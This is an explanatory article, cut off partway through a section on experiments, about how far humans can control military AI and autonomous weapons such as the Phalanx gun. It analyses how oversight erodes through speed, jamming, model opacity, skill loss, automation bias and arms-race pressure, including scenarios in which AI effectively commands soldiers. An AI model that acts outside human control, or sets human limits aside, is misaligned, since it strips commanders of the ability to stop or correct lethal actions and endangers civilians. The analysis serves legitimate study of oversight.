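# Human-machine teaming and the limits of full human control over military AI systems

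## What human control and human-machine teaming mean

Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and partly autonomous machines share a task and depend on each other to complete it. Armed forces apply the phrase loosely to software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, uncrewed aircraft that fly beside a crewed jet, and guns that track and shoot down missiles with little human help. Governments that field these systems usually say that a human stays in charge of the use of force. Critics doubt that anyone can be in charge at every moment of a fight that moves at computer speed. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using "control" to mean several different things, which can be distinguished in a single engagement at sea.

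### USS Gravely, January 2024

On 30 January 2024 an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. American warships had stopped dozens of earlier attacks, probably with interceptor missiles that hit their targets at least eight miles away. This time the ship stopped the missile with its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as the last line of defence. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, reports that a senior defence official confirmed the episode but would not explain why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first.

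Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* quotes Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, who put the missile's speed at about 600 miles an hour and the gun's burst at two to three seconds. He estimated that the missile was about four seconds from the ship when the rounds destroyed it. At that speed a missile covers a mile in six seconds, so the figures are consistent if the gun opened fire at roughly a mile. They are one analyst's estimates, but doubling them would make little difference to what follows.

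Phalanx has two main modes. In manual mode its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode the computer selects the threat, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, but an operator can override it and stop the attack. Lendon does not report which mode the Gravely's crew had set, but we can suppose it was automatic.

Full control means that a human has the knowledge, time and means to change or stop a system's action at any moment. The override gave the crew the means, and the radar track gave them some of the knowledge, but they lacked time. Somebody would have had to notice that the gun had picked the wrong object, be sure of it, and act within two or three seconds. The crew had most of their control earlier, when deciding whether to put the gun in automatic.

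Authority is the recognised right to decide. The ship's commanding officer held it throughout, and turning a switch does not transfer that authority to a computer. But a person can have the right to decide without a usable opportunity to exercise it, which is roughly the commanding officer's position once the gun has started firing.

Responsibility means answering for the result. If the burst had hit a friendly helicopter, an inquiry would have questioned the captain and the watch officers, and perhaps the engineers who wrote the software. Responsibility does not necessarily shrink with control, so people may have to answer for something they could not have stopped. Ships still face this kind of attack. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a single deployment in which USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles.

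### The targeting cycle

Military planners divide an attack into steps called the targeting cycle: finding a possible target, identifying it, selecting it for attack, attacking it, and assessing the result. Machines already perform all of these steps. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact sheet on the Phalanx gun, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions the gun performs by itself. The Navy first installed Phalanx in 1980, on USS Coral Sea.

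Finding means noticing that something is there. Phalanx does this with a search radar, while Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that applies AI to surveillance, uses algorithms that flag objects of interest in footage. The volume of data drives this kind of automation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept paper also known as Joint Concept Note 1/18, predicted that sensors would collect more data than people could handle in time.

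How hard a potential target is to identify depends on what it is and where it is. Phalanx has to pick out fast objects that threaten the ship, and engineers can write rules for much of that task. As a rule of thumb, the UK Ministry of Defence suggested that the more easily people can codify a task, the better a machine is likely to do it. It contrasted such tasks with an infantry assault in a town, where a soldier must judge whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. The ministry thought humans would remain better than machines at judging such situations for a long time. That forecast is now eight years old, and even then the ministry noted that machines were overtaking people at some kinds of image recognition.

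Selection is the point at which an object becomes something a force intends to destroy. In automatic mode, Phalanx's program selects targets. With other systems, the software proposes candidates and a person accepts or rejects them.

It is unclear what counts as an action in the attack itself. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a burst of two to three seconds fires between 150 and 225 rounds, and a full magazine of 1,550 lasts about twenty seconds. No one supervises individual rounds, and machine-gunners have never been asked to do so either. Anyone who demands that humans control "every action" has to specify whether an action is the round, the burst, the engagement or the whole patrol.

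The next step is assessment, which for a gun defending a ship means only checking whether it has destroyed the threat or should keep firing. After a strike on a building, people also need to know who was inside and whether the intelligence was right, which a gun's kill assessment cannot establish.

A machine that can run the entire cycle has therefore been at sea for more than four decades. It works against a narrow class of targets, in a setting with far less clutter than a street. The list of steps also omits the decision somebody has to make to switch the system on in a particular place, against a particular kind of target, for a particular length of time.

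### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually describe the human's role by its place in a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches and can veto actions that otherwise go ahead. A human out of the loop takes no part once the system is running. Phalanx can operate in all three ways.

| Setting | What the gun does | What the operator does | Position |
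|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Finds, evaluates and tracks the target, then recommends firing | Fires | In the loop |
| Automatic, with someone at the panel | Finds, selects, fires and assesses | Can override | On the loop |
| Automatic, with no one watching | The same | Nothing | Out of the loop |

The hardware is the same in every row. The weapon changes category when a sailor turns a switch or leaves a chair. Any rule that sorts weapons by loop position is therefore partly a rule about settings and staffing, and an inspector who examined the gun in port could not tell which position its crew would use at sea.

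The labels also do not distinguish operators who are well placed to exercise control from those who are not. An operator with four seconds to use a veto and an operator with ten minutes are both on the loop. Campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" since 2013 to rule out control that is only nominal, but what the demand requires remains in dispute.

Governments also define "autonomous" differently. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised systems, in which a person can halt an engagement. Semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, attack only targets an operator has chosen. Under this definition, Phalanx in automatic mode is a supervised autonomous weapon.

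In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition of "autonomous", which covered only systems capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. This allowed it to say that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that Phalanx was "very highly automated". The ministry acknowledged that people in technical discussions often call a system autonomous if it needs little oversight, however simple its workings, and that even a landmine can qualify under that usage.

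The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) have no international definition. The UN talks on LAWS characterise them broadly as weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening in those tasks. People who say that autonomous weapons are decades old may therefore be describing the same weapons as people who say that such weapons do not exist yet.

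### Teams and tools

"Teaming" describes a working relationship between humans and machines, whereas a human's position in, on or out of the loop describes who does what in a particular decision. People disagree about how much of a relationship "teaming" requires.

The military defines human-machine teaming broadly. The UK Ministry of Defence described it as "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems". Its favourite example was a 2005 chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs running three computers won, ahead of grandmasters with machines of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good process for working with the machine had mattered more than the strength of either partner. This is a fair argument for training people and software together, but chess programs were far weaker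 then than they are now, and chess players have complete information and are not under fire. The idea has still taken hold in defence circles. SCSP (2024), a guide to the subject by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Royal United Services Institute, predicts that interdependent human-machine teams will be central to how Western states deter or win a great-power war.

Researchers who study teams have wanted a stricter definition. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) searched the academic literature for a shared one. They mapped papers from 2021 onward by who cited whom, identified five clusters of research, and read the best-connected papers in each. They found no consistent terminology and only one elaborate definition. They thought it gave too much weight to the technology and too little to the team, so they wrote their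 own.

In the definition by Berretta and colleagues, one or more people and one or more AI systems that are at least partly autonomous work toward a common goal and depend on each other to reach it. Each side brings abilities that the other lacks, and roles shift during the work. The members communicate in both directions and share their intentions, a picture of the situation, and a "mental model", meaning an understanding of how the task works and what the others are likely to do. They also need to trust one another. Berretta and colleagues are psychologists, several of whom specialize in work, and they aimed partly to make jobs with AI more humane; they did not write the definition as a specification for gun crews.

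It has nonetheless entered the military debate through *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy study for the Swiss defence procurement agency. The study adopts the definition and tests military usage against it. In its example, a drone operator's image-recognition software spots a target, which the operator then bombs or passes to the artillery. This fits the British description, because a human, a robot and an AI have worked together effectively. Yet the drone and its software share no mental model with the operator, and no tasks move between them. Rickli and colleagues argue that if this counts as a team, the term is no longer informative.

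The study's alternative is a continuum from tool through collaborator to teammate. Along it, the relationship grows more complex, from one-way commands to two-way communication and tasks that change hands, and the technology has to be more mature to support it. A remotely piloted surveillance drone is at the tool end. Project Maven falls between tool and collaborator because its algorithms flag objects within a fixed task and have no part in deciding who does what. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one and handles much of its own flying, is further along. The study's example is the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, which flew alongside crewed aircraft in October 2023 under the control of an onboard AI system, but even this falls short of a teammate. The study places only "future capabilities" at the teammate end and concludes that much of what militaries call teaming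 is really the use of advanced tools, or at most collaboration.

Part of this judgement has aged quickly because it rests on the state of AI in early 2024, when Rickli and colleagues could still treat human-level problem-solving as a distant requirement. The placement of Maven also relies on the Pentagon's 2017 description of the programme, before its later use in war. Views were shifting even within the Geneva Centre, where *Human-Machine Teaming in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Air Power* (2023), an earlier article by two of the same researchers, had treated the move from tool to teammate as already under way. The complaint about vocabulary holds up better. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experimental studies and urge people to see AI as a genuine teammate. They found those studies largely by searching for the terms "human-AI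 teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", so whether a study was included depended heavily on how its own paper labelled the work.

One specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, told Rickli and colleagues that the exercise was misguided because machines differ from people and shouldn't be held to the standard of a human team. That may well be right for cockpit design, but the strict definition is still useful for thinking about control, because it makes clear a tension that is easy to miss with the loose one. Among the abilities that Maven lacked, the study lists "supporting, taking over, cooperating, or setting borders for the human". A machine that can take over a task, or limit what its human partner does, is a better teammate but harder to control. Rickli and colleagues hold that humans should retain control of the relationship. Anyone who wants both a full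 team and full control has to explain who decides when the roles change, and whether that person will have time to decide in combat.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a human to accept or reject, while an autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for human approval. The distinction matters in law and diplomacy because the UN talks concern weapons that engage targets without human intervention. Software that only makes recommendations can fall outside those talks, even if its recommendations lead to many deaths.

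In practice, weapon systems and decision-support systems are harder to separate than they seem. Phalanx in manual mode works much like a decision-support system attached to a gun, since it makes a recommendation and a sailor fires. Software on a headquarters computer may also shape more attacks than any single munition, because it can influence which targets a commander sees. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues on similar grounds that governments should treat the chain of software leading to an attack as a weapon system. The objections are that a human still makes a decision before the strike, and that a definition broad enough to include every planning tool would be hard to apply. The first objection is weaker when the human does little of the deciding.

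The American categories may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, and asked what safeguards would apply if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, warns that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

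### Three claims about losing control

People who say humans cannot keep control of military AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The most modest claim is that humans cannot supervise every action at every moment. Events can move too fast, as on the Gravely, and operators have limited attention. The UK Ministry of Defence describes trials in 2016 in which operators coped with up to four or five systems at once, as long as none needed concentration. When one did, the others lost much of the operator's attention. Reaction times, workload measurements and second-by-second accident records can help test this claim, but they show much less about whether people have given up the larger decisions. The Gravely's crew could not have followed the gun round by round, but somebody aboard had chosen its mode.

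Humans may lose practical authority even where they formally approve each decision. The UK Ministry of Defence warned of AI that filters information until only one rational choice remains, which would leave "the illusion of a human made decision". Approval logs are not enough to determine whether this has happened, because real and empty approvals look the same in them. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the machine's advice is wrong and researchers count how often people notice, and from wartime accounts of how long officers spent on each target and what information they saw.

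The most sweeping claim is that humans lose control altogether, so that no one can redirect or stop the system and no earlier human choice still limits what it does. Rickli and colleagues expect electronic warfare to disrupt communication between soldiers and their machines, and a jammed link can prevent an operator from calling off a weapon in flight. But a lost link does not by itself establish a total loss of control, because the operator may have fixed the target, area and time beforehand, and those limits may still hold. Testing the claim requires cases in which crews tried to intervene and failed, or in which a weapon attacked something outside the limits set for it.

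## Theory: how teaming moves decisions, and why constant control is hard to keep

A gunner who aims and fires by hand makes a decision with every shot. When a machine takes over the aiming and firing, people still make decisions, but at different times and about different things. They set limits on what the machine may attack, approve or reject what it proposes, and supervise it as it operates.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each drone took off with its targets and route already planned, flew and circled by itself, and checked the damage afterwards if the operator had scheduled a check. The operator watched all four, changed the plan when a threat appeared, asked for a later deadline when a drone was running late,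 and gave the commands to arm and fire. Firing was only partly the operator's choice, because the software blocked the command unless the situation met rules written in advance.

Setting limits also changes what a person decides about. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that the operators of guns like Phalanx set the range of speeds and approach angles that count as a threat. The gun then attacks anything within those limits, including friendly aircraft. A loitering munition flies a search pattern over an area and dives on anything that matches a type of target, such as a radar or a tank. A gunner needed only to judge the object in view, but whoever sets the limits for these weapons is deciding about objects nobody has seen yet, and so needs to foresee what might enter the area.

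An article in War on the Rocks predicts that humans will stay in command "at the mission level rather than manually performing every task". Senior officers have always worked that way, and teaming extends this role to the people who used to fire the weapons.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, expects people to remain in charge of human-machine teams. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), he calls this approach "centaur warfighting", after centaur chess, in which people and computers play on the same side. The name suggests that the human directs the machine, since a centaur has a human head on a horse's body.

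*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) disagrees with Scharre but sets out his case for human-machine teams. He argues that machines take in more data, react faster and strike more precisely, while people cope better with complicated or unexpected situations and can make moral judgements, so a team should outperform either alone. His model for such a team is C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It can engage targets without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre also accepts arrangements in which the human can only veto the machine's actions, and thinks they may become necessary as combat speeds up.

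Sparrow and Henschke use the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, to describe a team in which AI chooses the targets and sets the goals while people carry out its decisions. They expect such teams mainly because software has become good at planning and ranking faster than robots have become good at crossing mud or handling shells. On a warship, software could soon plan the route, run the air defences and prioritise targets, but people would still have to load the weapons and service the engines, which makes an officer easier to replace than a loader. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. An algorithm selects storage locations that save time, and workers receive instructions on a handheld device about what to fetch. They could not find the goods without the algorithm.

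Sparrow and Henschke also rely on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, which experimenters have measured in many settings. If an infantry headset marks someone as a threat using drone and satellite images the soldier cannot see, the soldier will rarely have good grounds to disagree, and disagreeing may endanger the squad. Over time, soldiers could come to treat such advice as orders, even though nobody decided to put a machine in command. Sparrow and Henschke add that quick machine targeting could save friendly lives, and that minotaurs would defeat centaurs, which gives every army a reason to adopt minotaurs.

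The two sides disagree even about existing equipment. Scharre cites C-RAM as an example of a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM and Phalanx are both minotaurs, because the operator is so unlikely to overrule the gun. Only a record of how often operators overrule the gun when it is wrong could settle the disagreement. Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn and depends on where the team's boundary is drawn. For example, a squad that takes orders from an AI may belong to a company that a human officer commands.

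The centaur model of human-machine teaming takes its name from chess, where the evidence now counts against it. In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast debate between Scharre and Sparrow, Scharre accepted that chess programs had become so strong that a human partner "just gets in the way". He described Kasparov's newer idea of the human as a shepherd, who picks the right program for the job and leaves it to play. The result may not carry over to war. Scharre also asked whether there are tasks that machines should not do even if they could do them better. An argument for human command on those grounds is stronger than one based on performance, because better software does not weaken it. But it means accepting that a force with humans in charge may sometimes fight less well.

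### Speed

The argument from speed has three premises: an attack sets a deadline, a person needs some minimum time to make a real decision, and one person makes hard decisions one after another. Cummings and Mitchell take the last premise from research on problem-solving. People can switch quickly between complex tasks but work on only one at a time, so the others wait in a queue.

An illustration with invented figures shows how the premises combine. A ship's radar first sees a missile at 27 kilometres, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 27,000 ÷ 300 = 90 seconds. If eight such missiles appear together and an officer needs 15 seconds to decide about each, the decisions take 8 × 15 = 120 seconds. The officer gets through six, and the last two missiles arrive first. In general, one person can keep up only if

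number of threats × time per decision ≤ detection distance ÷ speed.

The formula assumes that the missiles fly at constant speed, that the radar detects them all at once, and that a single officer decides about each one separately. It leaves out the time an interceptor needs to fly out. If that takes 30 seconds, the officer has time for only four decisions. But two officers who split the missiles between them would finish in 60 seconds, and one who approved the whole group in a single decision might need only 15. The calculation therefore rules out one person approving every shot separately, but not human decisions altogether.

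In the essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, predict that when such a queue builds up, some people will bundle many small decisions into one large approval. Others will accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. A person who approves a bundle knows less about what is in it, even though bundling sounds the most respectable of the three. Hill and Gerras think that armed forces will go on describing this as a human in the loop when the human is actually on the loop. They reason from the psychology of stress and offer no measurements of their own.

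The best reply is that the enemy does not set every deadline. In missile defence the attacker determines how much time there is, but a force planning to bomb a bridge can usually take another hour. States can accept a slower tempo where they have that choice. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) explained that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate that they can follow, even when that is less efficient. Hill and Gerras object that delays compound, since each later decision rests on older information. They are right about moving targets, but the objection matters less for a fixed target such as a bridge.

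Bainbridge argued that a process whose failures develop within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Speed is therefore a good reason to automate defence against missiles, but not to hurry the approval of planned strikes.

### Number of machines

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can run. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up. Then

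fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

For example, drones might have a neglect time of 5 minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds. After the operator deals with one drone, it can run unattended for 5 minutes, which is long enough for the operator to deal with ten others. Counting the first drone, the fan-out is 11.

The formula assumes identical machines that work independently, and it gives an upper bound. Eleven drones at 30 seconds each take up the whole 330-second cycle, so the operator never pauses and each drone needs help exactly when its turn comes. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the operator in the illustration should have seven drones.

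Cummings and Mitchell also correct the formula for waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each drone in the illustration waits 30 seconds, predicted capacity drops from 11 to 6. With waiting times from the study's simulation, predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Greater automation helped, but predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent when the operator had to deal only with exceptions.

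The number of robots one operator can manage, known as fan-out, also depends on how far the operator trusts them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can actually run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. They tested a model that includes this distinction and found that the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out. The worse the operator's estimate, the further actual fan-out fell below the theoretical figure.

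These formulas all measure whether machines are performing well, but a machine can perform well while nobody controls it. For example, a drone may fly perfectly for five minutes while a school bus pulls up beside its target. Full control leaves almost no neglect time because the operator has to keep watching, and as neglect time approaches zero, fan-out approaches one. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* about remotely driven robots, which take up nearly all of their operator's attention. A force that assigns eleven armed drones to one person therefore gives up full control of most of them.

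Armed forces can, however, choose a lower ratio. They can assign more operators or slow the machines down, since Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot can go longer without attention. They can also let ten drones search alone while the operator concentrates on the one about to attack. This is a sensible way to divide attention unless the attacks all come at once, in which case the operator faces the same queue as the officer with eight missiles. Only trials with real swarms can show how often that happens.

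### Lost communications

An operator can call off a distant weapon only while the communications link holds, and the war in Ukraine has made jamming an everyday problem for drone crews.

Olsen and Goodrich compare a communications delay to an operator's inattention, because in both cases the robot has to manage without instructions. Engineers address both in much the same way, by giving the robot enough autonomy to continue. But a weapon that can finish its mission despite jamming can also finish it without its operator, so protecting it from jamming also reduces its owner's control.

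Humans still choose what a weapon does when it loses contact. Its designers can make it return, circle, destroy itself or continue. Cummings and Mitchell say that most uncrewed vehicles can follow such a contingency plan, though the mission would probably suffer. In war the harm to the mission may be serious, because an enemy who learns that a drone turns back when it loses its link can easily stop it by breaking the link. That gives commanders a strong reason to have the drone continue instead.

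They might reply that they have kept control by setting limits beforehand. Schraagen calls this "bounded autonomy". In his view, no system is fully autonomous, because people choose the limits it works within, and those limits make meaningful human control possible.

Such limits can still apply when the communications link is lost, but they do not amount to full control, because they reflect what people knew when they set them. That knowledge is more likely to be out of date after six hours over a town than after ten minutes over open sea. Schraagen warns that general areas and general classes of target raise the risk of harm in populated places and of false matches. Whether such limits are legally sufficient is a separate question.

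### Opacity

Even with plenty of time and a working link, an operator has to know when to step in. According to the argument from opacity, operators often don't know this, because nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers wrote the rules that Phalanx follows, but a modern image-recognition model learns its rules from examples, and engineers can only partly interpret them.

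Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a weakness called brittleness. A model's performance can fall quickly outside the conditions it learned from, sometimes because of differences a person would think irrelevant. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Broad training data does not fully solve this problem. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it does well in European field tests, it may do worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical scenes.

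*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, adds that models produce wrong answers that sound confident, and that neither operators nor current systems can consistently catch these failures as they happen. An operator who relies on visible signs of trouble may therefore miss a failure.

Bainbridge made a related objection that does not depend on neural networks. When a computer decides faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what standard the person should use. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Better explanations of what a model is doing would help investigators afterwards, but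 would not give an operator more time to read them.

Commanders have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, which may hit their own troops or wreck their plans. In the War College debate, Scharre expected armed forces to value speed and precision but to hesitate over a machine that does something "spooky and weird", even if it turns out to help later. Sparrow said that people who expected AI to outperform humans would become "really cagey" when he asked whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew.

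That caution is a real restraint, but it works best on problems that show up in testing. A brittle model may behave well in every trial and fail for the first time in war, when the terrain is new and the enemy is trying to deceive it. Commanders can reject a weapon that looks erratic, but they have less protection against an unreliable one that performed well in testing.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge explained why people become worse at taking over from a machine as the machine improves. Her examples came from process plants and cockpits, but her reasoning applies to any system that relies on a person to take over when needed.

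Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the system and take over if it fails. But skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge that people build only by using it and seeing the results. Operators have to take over when something unusual is going wrong, so they need more skill than normal when they have had the least practice.

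Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automated system has no time to do this. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens, so they cannot keep the picture current by watching more closely.

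Another worry was that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Sparrow sees the same danger in military command. An army might hand decisions to machines and keep human generals in reserve, then find that the generals had lost the ability to take over.

Practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a period in each shift or train on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. Armed forces are better placed than factories to accept this because they already spend most of their time rehearsing for rare events, and even before automation many gunners had never fired at a real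 missile.

A more radical objection is that human decisions also fail, so losing human skill may matter less than it seems. Hill and Gerras doubt that human judgement is inherently better, and suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by an AI. They cite research in which decision-makers rated job applicants as less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. Because this research studied hiring, it is suggestive at most about targeting.

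The fair comparison for a machine is with real people, who get tired and frightened. But even if the machine does better on average, that does not settle who should handle the cases it gets wrong. The human is there for those cases, which are also the ones for which skill is hardest to maintain.

### Competition between rivals

A state could respond to these difficulties by fighting more slowly, with fewer machines and more training, but the argument from competition is that this would put it at too great a disadvantage against rivals that did not. Sparrow said in the debate that armed forces may feel compelled to adopt AI command because of what the enemy is doing, or what they think it is doing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how rivals can drive each other to invest more. Policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overestimate them because they fear investing too little.

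A simple two-player game shows what the argument requires. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval for every attack or drop it. The payoffs are illustrative and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's listed first.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops approval | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by dropping approval whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps approval, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both drop approval and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping it.

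The result depends on the order of the payoffs. A side must gain an advantage by dropping human approval while its rival keeps it, and being the only side to keep approval must be worse than both sides dropping it. Both sides must also be worse off when neither keeps approval than when both do. The game also assumes that the players choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement.

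Now suppose that weapons without human approval often hit friendly forces or risk starting a war by accident, so that dropping approval while B keeps it is worth only 2.5 to A. A's best choice is then to keep approval if B keeps it (3 against 2.5) and to drop it if B drops it (2 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint can last only while each side trusts the other, which is difficult when approval is a software setting that an inspector cannot see. If A can accept a slower tempo, keeping approval while B drops it is also worth slightly more than joining the race, say 2.2 against 2, so A should keep approval whatever B does.

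Nobody knows which of these games describes real rivals. Scharre observed in 2023 that armed forces had adopted AI slowly. It took up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, although a former defence secretary had called it his top priority. This suggests that the US did not fear immediate defeat, but the figure is three years old, and bureaucracy may explain the slow adoption as well as caution does. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* gives another reason not to rely on past restraint. Until a few years ago, keeping a human in the loop was hardly a choice in cyber operations, because the technology could not complete an attack without one.

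The benefits of automation probably also differ from one decision to another. Automatic fire against incoming missiles offers a large advantage because a defender who waits may not survive. When a government is deciding whether to start a war, saving a few minutes is usually worth little compared with the harm a mistake could do. Sparrow expects armed forces to adopt machine targeting quickly, but he firmly opposes starting a war because a machine has chosen to. He also warns that the competition pushing armed forces to give machines battlefield command pushes them towards letting machines decide on first strikes.

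## Experiments and surveys: how people use a machine's advice

Much of the theory depends on how people respond to a machine's advice. Sparrow and Henschke, for example, expect soldiers to treat a headset's advice as an order. Researchers can test such predictions by giving people tasks with known right answers and advice that is sometimes wrong.

In the 1990s, psychologists described automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Many of the early studies dealt with pilots. The psychologists distinguished two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a house that software has wrongly linked to a fighter. A person makes an error of omission by overlooking something the machine did not flag, such as the school next door. People can also trust a machine too little and reject advice that is better than their own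 judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Over-reliance on a machine's advice can affect people's decisions even after they stop receiving it. In the 2023 experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with the help of a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

### What a reviewer adds

An example with invented figures shows how these errors combine. Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who judged every vehicle independently would correct 60 of the errors, raising accuracy from 90 to 96 per cent. If the reviewer defers to the software half the time, they correct only 30, and accuracy rises to 93 per cent.

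The example so far assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct label to a wrong one. If the reviewer wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the 900 correct labels, the 45 added errors bring the total to 115, more than the software made alone. The break-even rate is 30 ÷ 900, or about 3.3 per cent, so when a machine is usually right, even a slightly over-suspicious reviewer can add more errors than they correct.

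If 100 of the software's 1,000 labels are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 30 of them leaves 70 errors, while one who changes 30 correct labels to wrong ones leaves 130. The two reviewers look the same in an approval log, because each changed 30 labels. These error counts also leave out vehicles that the software failed to detect, since the reviewer has no label to check.

### Random advice about whom to kill

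The most striking evidence of deference comes from a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The mission was built around a memory test. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

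The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. The robot said at the start that it could make mistakes. Its answers were worthless, because its program made it contradict the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

In the first experiment, 135 students changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. In the second experiment, 423 American adults recruited online changed their answers in 67.3 per cent of such rounds. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Participants followed the robot about as often in their decisions about the missile.

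The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students responded the same way to a life-sized machine in the room and to a projection of it. Online, a humanoid that talked and gestured changed 67.9 per cent of answers, compared with 65.1 per cent for a plain device that displayed its verdict in a text box.

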